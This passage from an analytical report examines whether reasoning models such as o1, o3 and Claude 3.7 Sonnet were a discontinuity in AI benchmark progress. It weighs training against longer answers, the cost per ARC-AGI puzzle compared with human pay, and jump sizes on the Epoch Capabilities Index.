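On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a large set of school competition mathematics, the best score took answers about 30 times as long as the older model's. The score rose 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in answer length. On GPQA Diamond, the answers were more than ten times as long.

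The straight line is least reliable at the lowest scores, where Ord needs it most for Mock AIME. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the true curve probably flattens there. In that case, a short answer from the reasoning model would score higher than the line predicts, and training would account for more of the jump. Ord says that training still accounts for the smaller part with any S-shaped curve he fits.

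A rough bound supports Ord's view that most of the 49-point gain came from longer output. Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. If Ord's line passes through the score with reasoning off, the first increase accounts for 8 to 15 of the 45 points he credits to length. Suppose longer output did not raise the score at all in this range, and those points came from training instead. Training's part would then rise from 4 points to between 12 and 19, still well under half of the total.

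Longer answers also account for most of the gain when it is measured in log-odds. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 8% on Mock AIME, a figure chosen for illustration, training would raise the score to 12% under Ord's split, and longer answers would then raise it to 57%. Training would account for about 17% of the gain in log-odds, compared with 8% in percentage points.

The assumption about the starting model is harder to check. Anthropic may have improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. As Ord notes, his 4, 6 and 9 points would then include those improvements, and the true gain from training would be even smaller. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product, and if Anthropic had already trained it on some reasoning tasks, comparing it with its successor would understate what such training can do.

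In February 2026, a commenter named Peter, responding to a later essay by Ord, objected that public comparisons of this kind mix changes in the base model, later training and test settings. He considers them good evidence that longer answers matter now, but weak evidence for a general law. The objection is fair, since the decomposition covers one pair of models from one company, and its three tests do not include FrontierMath or ARC-AGI.

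ARC-AGI offers a cruder comparison, based on time per puzzle. o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize found that o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. A user who gave both the same time limit would have had little reason to choose o1-preview, at least on these puzzles.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Reinforcement learning taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successor to use the extra length, as Ord acknowledges, so his 45 points do not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained as much by writing more. Training and computing depend on each other, and the two comparisons divide the credit for their combined effect differently.

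Rough numbers for o1 on AIME 2024 show the size of that combined effect. If training accounted for the same share of o1's gain as it did of Claude's gain on Mock AIME, o1 would have scored about 15% at GPT-4o's budget. The low end of OpenAI's chart, where o1 uses about a hundredth of its largest budget, suggests about 20%.

| Model | Budget of one GPT-4o answer | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 votes) |
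| o1 | about 15–20% (estimated) | 74.4% (one answer) |

Training without extra computing adds about 5 to 11 points, and extra computing without training adds about 4. Together they add 65, so at least 50 of those points appear only when a model has both.

The next table converts the comparisons into years, using the two rates from AIME's earlier trend, 2.3 and 11.5 points a year. Both rates come from single answers.

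| Comparison of o1 with GPT-4o | Gain | Jump on the trend from GPT-3 | Jump on the trend from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 65 points | 28 years | 5.3 years |
| Both at the large budget | 61 points | 26 years | 5.0 years |
| Both at the small budget | 5–11 points | 2–4 years | 2–7 months |

Holding computing per task fixed at a large budget removes almost none of the jump, while holding it fixed at a small budget removes about nine-tenths. The large-budget figures are more relevant to what AI systems could do, since no known way of using more computing with GPT-4o would have solved most of the exam. The small-budget figures are more relevant to how much ability a fixed amount of computing could provide.

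### The gain measured in training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI avoid test points altogether. They estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. First they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of ordinary models from the same family:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(a + b \log C)$$

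Here *C* is training compute, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. Reading the curve backwards from the reasoning model's score gives the compute an ordinary model would have needed, and

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C_{\text{needed}}}{C_{\text{old}}}$$

The estimated gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond is about ninefold. Estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and Mock AIME range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg believe that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute that went into these models, so a tenfold gain took very little extra compute.

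A gain in compute converts to years by way of the earlier yearly growth factor *g*:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{compute-equivalent gain})}{\ln g}$$

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same compute, a gain assumed in the table to be threefold a year.

| Earlier yearly growth | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
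|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone, 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Better algorithms alone, 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Both together, 12-fold | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

A gain of 1, the bottom of the range, equals zero years of progress. All these figures slightly overstate the size of the discontinuity because they don't subtract the few months that passed between the models.

For Ho and Berg's estimate, 1.7 years is a more consistent conversion than the 0.9 years given by the combined rate of 12. The later models in each family had better algorithms as well as more compute, but Ho and Berg's curve relates the whole improvement to compute. Moving along the curve by a factor of four therefore already includes about a year of algorithmic progress. The combined rate would suit a gain measured with algorithms held constant, which would be larger than tenfold. Ho and Berg warn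 that ignoring other algorithmic progress may make their estimate too low.

At fourfold annual growth, a jump would need a compute-equivalent gain of about a million to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The top of the range is far below that, so this method is consistent with the lower estimates for AIME but not with the 28-year estimate.

The compute-equivalent gain does not hold computing per answer fixed, so it grows when the reasoning model writes more. Ho and Berg divide Claude's gain with extended reasoning by its gain without it and find that training and longer answers contribute about equally. Because the gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives about threefold each, equivalent to roughly ten months of growth at fourfold a year.

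Their even split differs from Ord's finding that longer answers produced most of the gain, partly because they credit training with everything that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended reasoning off. Its answers were already two to three times as long in that mode, and Ord attributes the effect of that extra length to longer answers instead. Part of the difference also comes from measuring in multiples of compute instead of test points.

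The gain also depends on the task. For Claude, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI runs, reasoning models did no better on average than ordinary ones. The figure of 1.7 years therefore applies to these mathematics and science tests, not to AI in general.

### The released o3 against o1 at similar cost

The released o3 is fairer to compare with o1 on ARC-AGI-1 than o3-preview, because it had neither o3-preview's direct training on the puzzles nor its very large computing budget. It is also smaller than o3-preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

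Both models have low, medium and high settings for how long they reason. The table gives their scores on the semi-private set.

| Setting | o1 | o1's cost per puzzle | Released o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.5% | $0.43 | 41% | 20.5 points |
| Medium | 31% | $0.79 | 53% | 22 points |
| High | 35% | $1.31 | 60.8% | 25.8 points |

ARC Prize published the low and medium scores for o3 in April 2025. The medium score is slightly conservative because o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37, so ARC Prize left that setting off the leaderboard. ARC Prize published the full score about two months later in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, with a cost of $0.50 per puzzle.

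Interpolating between o1's low and medium settings gives it a score of about 23% at that price of $0.50, which is 38 points below o3's. But much of this lead may come from a price cut. On ARC-AGI-2, o3's medium setting cost $2.52 per puzzle in April. Its high setting cost $0.83 in the later test, even though it tends to use more tokens, so the price per token had apparently fallen by at least a factor of three.

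At April's prices, o3's high setting would have cost at least $1.50 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, slightly more than o1's high setting. o1 gains about 30 points for every tenfold increase in cost, so it would have scored about 37% at $1.50, reducing o3's lead to 24 points. If the price had fallen fivefold, o3's cost at April's prices would be $2.50 and its lead about 17 points.

Even without price cuts, dollars are an imperfect measure of computing. DeepSeek's R1 used about 6,000 tokens per puzzle and o1's low setting about 7,000, and their scores were within five points of each other, but o1 cost seven times as much. Some of that difference may reflect the extra computing a larger model needs, and some may be a higher profit margin.

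A lead of 17 to 24 points at similar cost is still a clear improvement. ARC-AGI-1 scores had risen by about 7.8 points a year from GPT-3 to o1, using ARC Prize's later figure of 35% for o1. On that trend, and allowing for the four months between the releases of o1 and o3, the released o3 represents about two or three years of progress. o3-preview's lower score of 75.7% represented six years. The released o3's 60.8% was about where the trend in the best systems of any kind would have put the record by spring 2025.

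Ord estimates a smaller gain from o1 to o3 in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He reads OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens and finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Tripling o1's budget would raise its ARC-AGI-1 score by about 14 points. This is somewhat less than o3's lead of 17 to 24 points. The difference could reflect differences between tests or a price cut of more than fivefold.

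Beyond a certain point, extra spending stopped helping. o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing per question, scored 59.3% at its high setting and cost $4.16 per puzzle. o3 at its high setting scored slightly more for an eighth of the price.

By mid-2025, a reasoning model could also beat an ordinary one on a very small budget. ARC Prize measured xAI's ordinary model Grok 3 at 5.5% for 0.93 cents per puzzle, and the reasoning model Grok 3 mini, at its low setting, at 16.5% for 0.99 cents. Grok 3 mini is much smaller, so each token costs less and it can write more of them for the same money. When the budget is fixed in dollars instead of tokens, a developer can use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which tripled the score on these puzzles.

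## What the jump is worth when computing per task may grow

Developers can increase their budgets. In December 2024, OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test o3-preview at two very different levels of spending on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The costs below use ARC Prize's prices from December 2025.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
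| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing and scored 11.8 points more. Since 172 is a little over two factors of ten, the return was

$$\frac{11.8}{\log_{10} 172} \approx 5.3 \text{ points per tenfold increase}$$

The figure is similar for the 400 public puzzles, where the score rose by 8.7 points for about 86 times as many tokens, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase.

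On the same test, o1 had gained about 30 points per tenfold increase in cost when it reasoned for longer. o3-preview had less room to improve from 75.7%, but o1's return was still about four times as large in log-odds. Running more samples at the larger setting let o3-preview solve about a dozen more puzzles, at a cost of about $38,000 each.

### Why the dollar figures changed

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model has no price. ARC Prize estimates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens o3-preview used by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has twice switched which model's price it uses.

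In the original figures, the larger setting cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price. One row of its table still seems to use that price, since it lists 111 million tokens at $66,772, or about $600 per million. At that rate, the two settings would cost about $200 and $34,000 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current figures of $26 and $4,560 per puzzle.

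The amount of computing did not change, but the price assigned to it affects any comparison with later models. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares o3-preview's smaller setting, at $200 per puzzle, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% at $0.493 per puzzle, about a 400-fold fall in cost. At the price ARC Prize adopted three weeks later, the fall is a little over 50-fold.

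Companies also change the prices of models they already sell. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports an 80% price cut for the company's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which the company credited to more efficient operation. A cut of that size reduces the cost of each task to a fifth of what it was without changing the model's scores.

### Ord's five-year estimate

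In January 2025, Toby Ord argued in an essay for Forethought that many people had misread the o3-preview result. ARC Prize had plotted scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, which made o3-preview look only somewhat more expensive than o1. But o3-preview's smaller setting used more than 10 times as much computing as o1's low setting, and its larger setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The two models were never tested at equal cost, so the chart could not show how much better o3-preview was for the same money.

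o1's high setting scored 35% at $1.31 per puzzle, and o3-preview's smaller setting cost about 20 times as much. By a rough calculation, if o3-preview lost 5.3 points for each tenfold cut in its budget, it would still have scored about 69% at o1's cost. If it lost 30 points for each tenfold cut, as o1 did, it would have scored about 36%, almost the same as o1. The December results are consistent with either rate. The released o3 later scored 17 to 24 points higher than o1 at similar cost, which showed that OpenAI had made a real improvement between o1 and o3, though a smaller one than the chart suggested.

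Ord thought o3-preview was probably better than o1 at equal cost, but he considered the evidence weak. A straight line on a logarithmic axis was not enough to show an improvement, since simple repeated sampling can produce one too. A steeper line, or a curve that levels off at a higher score, would be more convincing. He asked developers to test their old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost so that readers could compare them directly.

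He then converted the extra cost into years. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and computing itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these lower costs by about a factor of four each year. o3-preview cost about $3,000 per puzzle at the prices of the time, and an untrained person would solve one for about $3, so the gap was 1,000-fold:

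$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{cost ratio})}{\ln(\text{yearly fall in cost})} = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4} \approx 5$$

On this view, OpenAI spent enough in 2024 to show what would be affordable in about 2030. Ord wrote that the result showed "where 5 years of progress should take us", and that it was a mistake to credit the gain from 32% to 88% to three months of work. His best guess was that AI would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

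Ord's figure of five years measures how long the score would take to become affordable, so it isn't the size of a discontinuity. A larger figure would mean that more of the result came from spending, not that the result was more impressive.

He cautioned that the threefold rate was uncertain and came from training, so progress in inference might be faster or slower. He added that researchers might run out of ways to make models more efficient, although he guessed that improvements of more than 1,000-fold were still possible.

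### How fast the cost fell

The cost of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell much faster than Ord expected. The last column of this table compares each system's cost per puzzle with the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid people.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Multiple of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1, high setting | 35% | $1.31 | 0.3 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
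| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | 910 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, high setting | 60.8% | $0.50 | 0.1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 | 0.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | 0.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) | 9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
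| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 0.4 |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize announced the GPT-5.2 Pro result in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, and described the result as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. At Ord's rate, that improvement would have taken 4.3 years.

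*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, is the source of the two 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3-preview's best score for less than $3, the amount Ord had used for what a person would cost. That was about 2,400 times cheaper than o3-preview, a drop that would have taken 5.6 years at Ord's rate but took about 14 months. His forecast of less than six years was right, but the result he associated with 2030 arrived in early 2026.

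Opus 4.6 is the cheapest of these systems to beat 87.5%, but later models may be cheaper. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026) says GPT-5.6 scores above 90% at "a negligible cost per task" but gives no price. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, but at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

Vahdati and colleagues caution that the 390-fold fall "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning newer models run fewer samples at once. The token counts support this. GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per puzzle, almost certainly used far fewer tokens than the 57 million o3-preview used, because buying that many for $11.64 would require a price of about 20 cents per million, one four-hundredth of o3-pro's.

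Needing fewer samples is real progress, since a model that is usually right gains less from voting across samples. But the 1,024-sample run makes the starting cost look high. OpenAI chose that setting to see how high the score would go, and ARC Prize did not test any setting between 6 and 1,024 samples. If the score had levelled off at 100 samples, o3-preview could have reached 87.5% for about $445 per puzzle, and the cost would have fallen only 38-fold by GPT-5.2 Pro.

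o3's smaller compute setting is a better starting point for measuring how fast costs fell. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI at $26 per task in December 2024, and eleven months later Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same at $0.49 per task. This drop of more than 50-fold would have taken about 2.9 years at Ord's rate, so costs fell about three times as fast as he assumed, even with the most wasteful run excluded.

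Costs have fallen more slowly on other tests. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined Epoch AI's token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on the OTIS Mock AIME. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is also about 5-fold, but it is based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

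Their work also supports Ord's assumptions. They looked separately at models that anyone can download, because competition keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, the same figure Ord used. Competition between sellers explains some of the remaining difference. Prices also fell much faster for high scores, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

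Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise estimates that the inference cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in those eight months.

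| Yearly fall in cost | Evidence | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Ord's assumption | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold | Low end of the later estimates | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | High end of the later estimates | 3.0 years |
| 31-fold | Best scores on GPQA Diamond | 2.0 years |
| 390-fold | ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.2 years |

Ord's estimate was therefore somewhat too long for AI tests in general and about four times too long for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-1 figure may exaggerate how quickly abilities become cheap. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 had also been public since 2019, and Vahdati and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning rather than preparation for this kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

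### Cost as a share of what a person would charge

Ord's comparison with a person's pay works well for ARC-AGI-1 because all the puzzles are small. Other tests include tasks that take a person hours, and an AI system can spend more on those without becoming a worse bargain. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this the basis of a reply to Ord. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the useful measure is

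$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of the AI's work on a task}}{\text{cost of a person's work on the same task}}$$

If a model takes on a job ten times as long and spends ten times as much, the ratio of its cost to a person's cost for the same job stays the same. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising this ratio. Those gains run out when the AI costs as much as the person it would replace, whereas a model that does longer jobs at a constant ratio can keep improving. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the second kind, but the charts in its post use invented data to illustrate the argument.

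By this definition, o3-preview's result at the larger setting was a clear case of inference scaling. The puzzles stayed the same size while the cost ratio rose from about 0.3 for o1 to 5 and then to about 910. Redwood Research's argument therefore supports Ord's reading of the ARC-AGI result, though Redwood disputes his wider concern that AI progress depends on increasingly expensive answers.

Ord later examined that concern using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If time horizons and the cost of running AI on tasks of that length both triple each year, AI's cost relative to a person's stays the same, but if the cost grows faster, AI becomes less competitive. Ord found moderate evidence that AI's cost for each hour of equivalent human work was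 rising.

A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. On tasks that each model had completed and whose length was close to its time horizon, the model typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise from one leading model to the next. Limiting the AI's spending to a quarter, an eighth or even a thirty-second of human cost barely slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

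The two analyses reach different conclusions mainly because they measure cost differently. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. According to the later analysis, that budget also has to cover much longer tasks, since successes on those raise the horizon too. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. METR had also calculated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 using o1's high price per token.

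This criticism is persuasive, but counting only successes has its own bias, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed attempts raises the cost ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3, because their failures were also expensive. On the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, o1-preview and o1 are also notably more expensive than other models. The early reasoning models were thus less economical than their successors, although they still cost less than people on METR's tasks. According to the analysis, ARC-AGI is an area where large amounts of extra computing greatly improve results.

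The cost of having a person solve the puzzles is uncertain too. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which an average online worker solved 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. If each attempt costs $5, a correct answer from that worker costs about $6.50, compared with about $2 from Opus 4.6. But their survey also puts the most efficient leading models at 20 to 40 times the cost of "human cognitive effort", so the comparison depends on what counts as the cost of a person's thinking.

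On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817. The model played only some of the benchmark's roughly 150 games, so each game must have cost at least seven times the roughly $17.78 that a person received for completing one. If ARC Prize counted only the energy a person's brain uses, priced as electricity, a human attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

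More reasoning did not always make those runs more expensive. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% for about $26,000 at its maximum. A model that figures out a game sooner can finish it in fewer moves, which may save more money than the extra reasoning costs.

### Whether spending had a trend of its own

Developers were already spending more on record scores, so some of o3-preview's extra cost could have continued that trend. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, a new record three months after the last one would cost about 1.3 to 2.1 times as much. The smaller setting of o3-preview cost about 20 times as much as o1's high setting, and the larger one cost about 3,500 times as much.

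AI Impacts' formula for exponential trends converts these increases into years of earlier growth in spending:

| o3-preview setting | Cost compared with o1 | At 18-fold a year | At 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 samples | about 20 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,024 samples | about 3,500 times | 2.6 years | 7.2 years |

Both jumps in spending are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even at the slower rate of growth. These estimates are rough because the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025, so most of the record comes from after o1 and is not a true earlier trend. Greenblatt's program search had also relied on many samples, but o3-preview's samples were full chains of thought, and together they cost far more than the trend would suggest.

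The 1,024-sample run of o3-preview was unusually expensive, and later models beat its score for less money. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 96% in February 2026 at about 1/640 of the cost per puzzle.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much progress depends on rising spending. They fit

$$\text{log-odds(score)} = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(\text{cost of running the test})$$

where *t* is time in years and *b* is the yearly improvement at a fixed cost. They then compare *b* with the yearly improvement when the formula leaves cost out. For models that offered the best score for their price, the results were:

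| Test | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 | 0.89 |

Rising costs account for about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond but only about 15% on the mock AIME. Ord found that longer answers produced 92% of Claude's gain on the mock AIME, but over a shorter period. He compared two models released a few months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues followed prices for 19 months, which was long enough for developers to make long reasoning cheap. On the mock AIME, a $0.10 run could match the score of a $1.00 run from about three months earlier.

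### Jumps that money bought

AI Impacts' formula has no term for cost, so a jump counts regardless of its cause. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge set size records partly because their backers were willing to pay for something much larger than any before. Nuclear weapons needed a new discovery and a huge wartime budget. By the same standard, o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI is a valid record even though it cost $456,000.

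A forecaster still has good reason to separate spending from better technology. Budgets are easier to predict than inventions, and a company can raise spending 1,000-fold only when it starts from a small amount. Inference spending also recurs, since OpenAI would have had to pay again for every new puzzle. Training is more like building a ship or a bridge, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over all of a model's users.

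Tracking the best score under a cost limit separates the two. With a limit of $5 per puzzle, about what ARC Prize paid people, the best score among the general-purpose models in the table above rose from 35% in December 2024 to 60.8% with the released o3, 68% with Grok 4, 75% with Gemini 3 Pro and 93% with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a limit, the record rose from 35% to 87.5% in December 2024 and then gained only 3 points in the next year. The largest single gain under the limit was about 26 points, half the largest gain without a limit.

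A single sample from o3-preview would have cost about $4.45, which is within the limit, but ARC Prize's table has no score for one sample. If that score was well above 35%, the best score within the cost limit also rose sharply in December 2024, and later gains were smaller.

By early 2026 the two records were three points apart. OpenAI's spending had produced an 87.5% score about 14 months earlier than a budget that would pay a person to solve the puzzles. OpenAI could not have repeated this, because another 172-fold increase would have cost about $780,000 per puzzle and, at the same rate of return, would have added the last 12 points available on the test.

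## One-off jump or faster trend: evidence from scales that combine many tests

Combining many tests on one scale can ease the problems of floors, ceilings and short records that affect single tests, because easy tests can track the early models and hard tests the later ones. Such a scale can also cover enough time to distinguish a level jump, which is a one-off rise above the trend line, from a slope change, which is a lasting increase in the yearly rate.

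### How easy and hard tests fit on one scale

The best-known combined scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, and assumes that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

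Ho and colleagues used this S-shaped formula, where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the slope. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The ECI treats each whole test as one question and the model's score on it as the probability of a correct answer.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.2:

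| Model's ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 140 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 150 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. When it goes from 120 to 130, the easy test's score rises 38 points and the hard test's rises less than 2. From 150 to 160, it is the other way round.

In practice, researchers know only the scores, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together. A model that took both an easy test and a hard one links the two. If it scores 88.1% on the easy test and 11.9% on the hard one, its log-odds are 2 and −2. With a slope of 0.2 for both tests, the model's ability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart. Researchers can then compare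 a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini links the OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath because it took both tests. At its medium setting, it scored 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, and a single ability value of about 142 has to fit both scores.

The ability scale has no maximum, so a strong model's score can keep rising after it reaches the top score on the easy tests. A zero on a hard test matters little, because easier tests still separate the weak models. An older model that was never tested on FrontierMath is also placed on the scale if it has results on at least four other tests.

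The scale assumes that one underlying ability explains most scores, so a model that is much better at mathematics than at programming gets a number that describes neither ability well. GPT-6 Astra, for example, first scored 166 overall, but Lee puts it at 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Developers can also tune their models to popular tests, which raises the overall score without an equal gain in general ability.

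Epoch AI explains that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the S-shaped curve being right. Because the index uses that curve, it builds in the log-odds view and doesn't settle the choice between log-odds and raw points.

### The size of the jump on the ECI

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale. These numbers are arbitrary, but dividing a gain by a yearly rate cancels the unit and gives a result in years.

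In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 stood at 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on the same day as o1-preview. o1-mini scored 136.6, slightly above o1-preview's 135.8, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. Epoch AI puts the rate for ordinary models at 6 points a year, so the discontinuity size for o1-mini is

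$$\frac{136.6 - 130.0}{6} - 0.23 \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose only 3 points a year, and at that rate the jump equals about 2 years of progress. The table also includes a longer record from an older version of the index, which goes back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The o1-mini and o1 jumps both start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so o1's jump includes o1-mini's. The ranges in brackets come from Epoch AI's 90% range for the new model's score.

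| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's jump | o1's jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2.0 years (0.8 to 2.4) | 3.7 years (3.1 to 4.1) |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 1.1 years (−0.1 to 1.4) | 2.0 years (1.5 to 2.2) |
| Ordinary models up to GPT-4.5 | 6 | 0.9 years (0.3 to 1.1) | 1.6 years (1.3 to 1.8) |

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the earlier rate of progress, which is larger. GPT-4's 90% range is 120.8 to 130.1. If its score was at the low end, the rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 7.3 points a year, and o1-mini's jump was worth about 0.7 years of progress at that rate. If its score was at the high end, GPT-4 was already as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the earlier rate was zero and the jump can't be converted into years.

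The rate of 3 points a year is probably too low. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run at the top of the index. A trend measured from that peak through the stall that followed looks slow. The rate of 6 points a year has a different weakness. It includes ordinary models released up to February 2025, which nobody could have used to judge o1 when it appeared.

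None of these jumps comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and here a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the shortfall. A ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required a score of about 161 if progress had been 3 points a year, or 191 if it had been 6. Models first passed 161 in April 2026, and none has reached 191.

The index also suggests that o1-mini alone was not a clear break. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record by an ordinary model ran from about 127 to 138 in mid-September 2024, and o1-mini was inside it. By mid-December, the top of the interval was only about 139, and o1 scored well above that.

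### Eight curves tested on later data

A jump in years compares only a few models. In April 2026, Epoch AI used whole series of results to ask whether progress had sped up. It used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- the Combined Math Index, which Epoch AI built for the study;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual classification problems.

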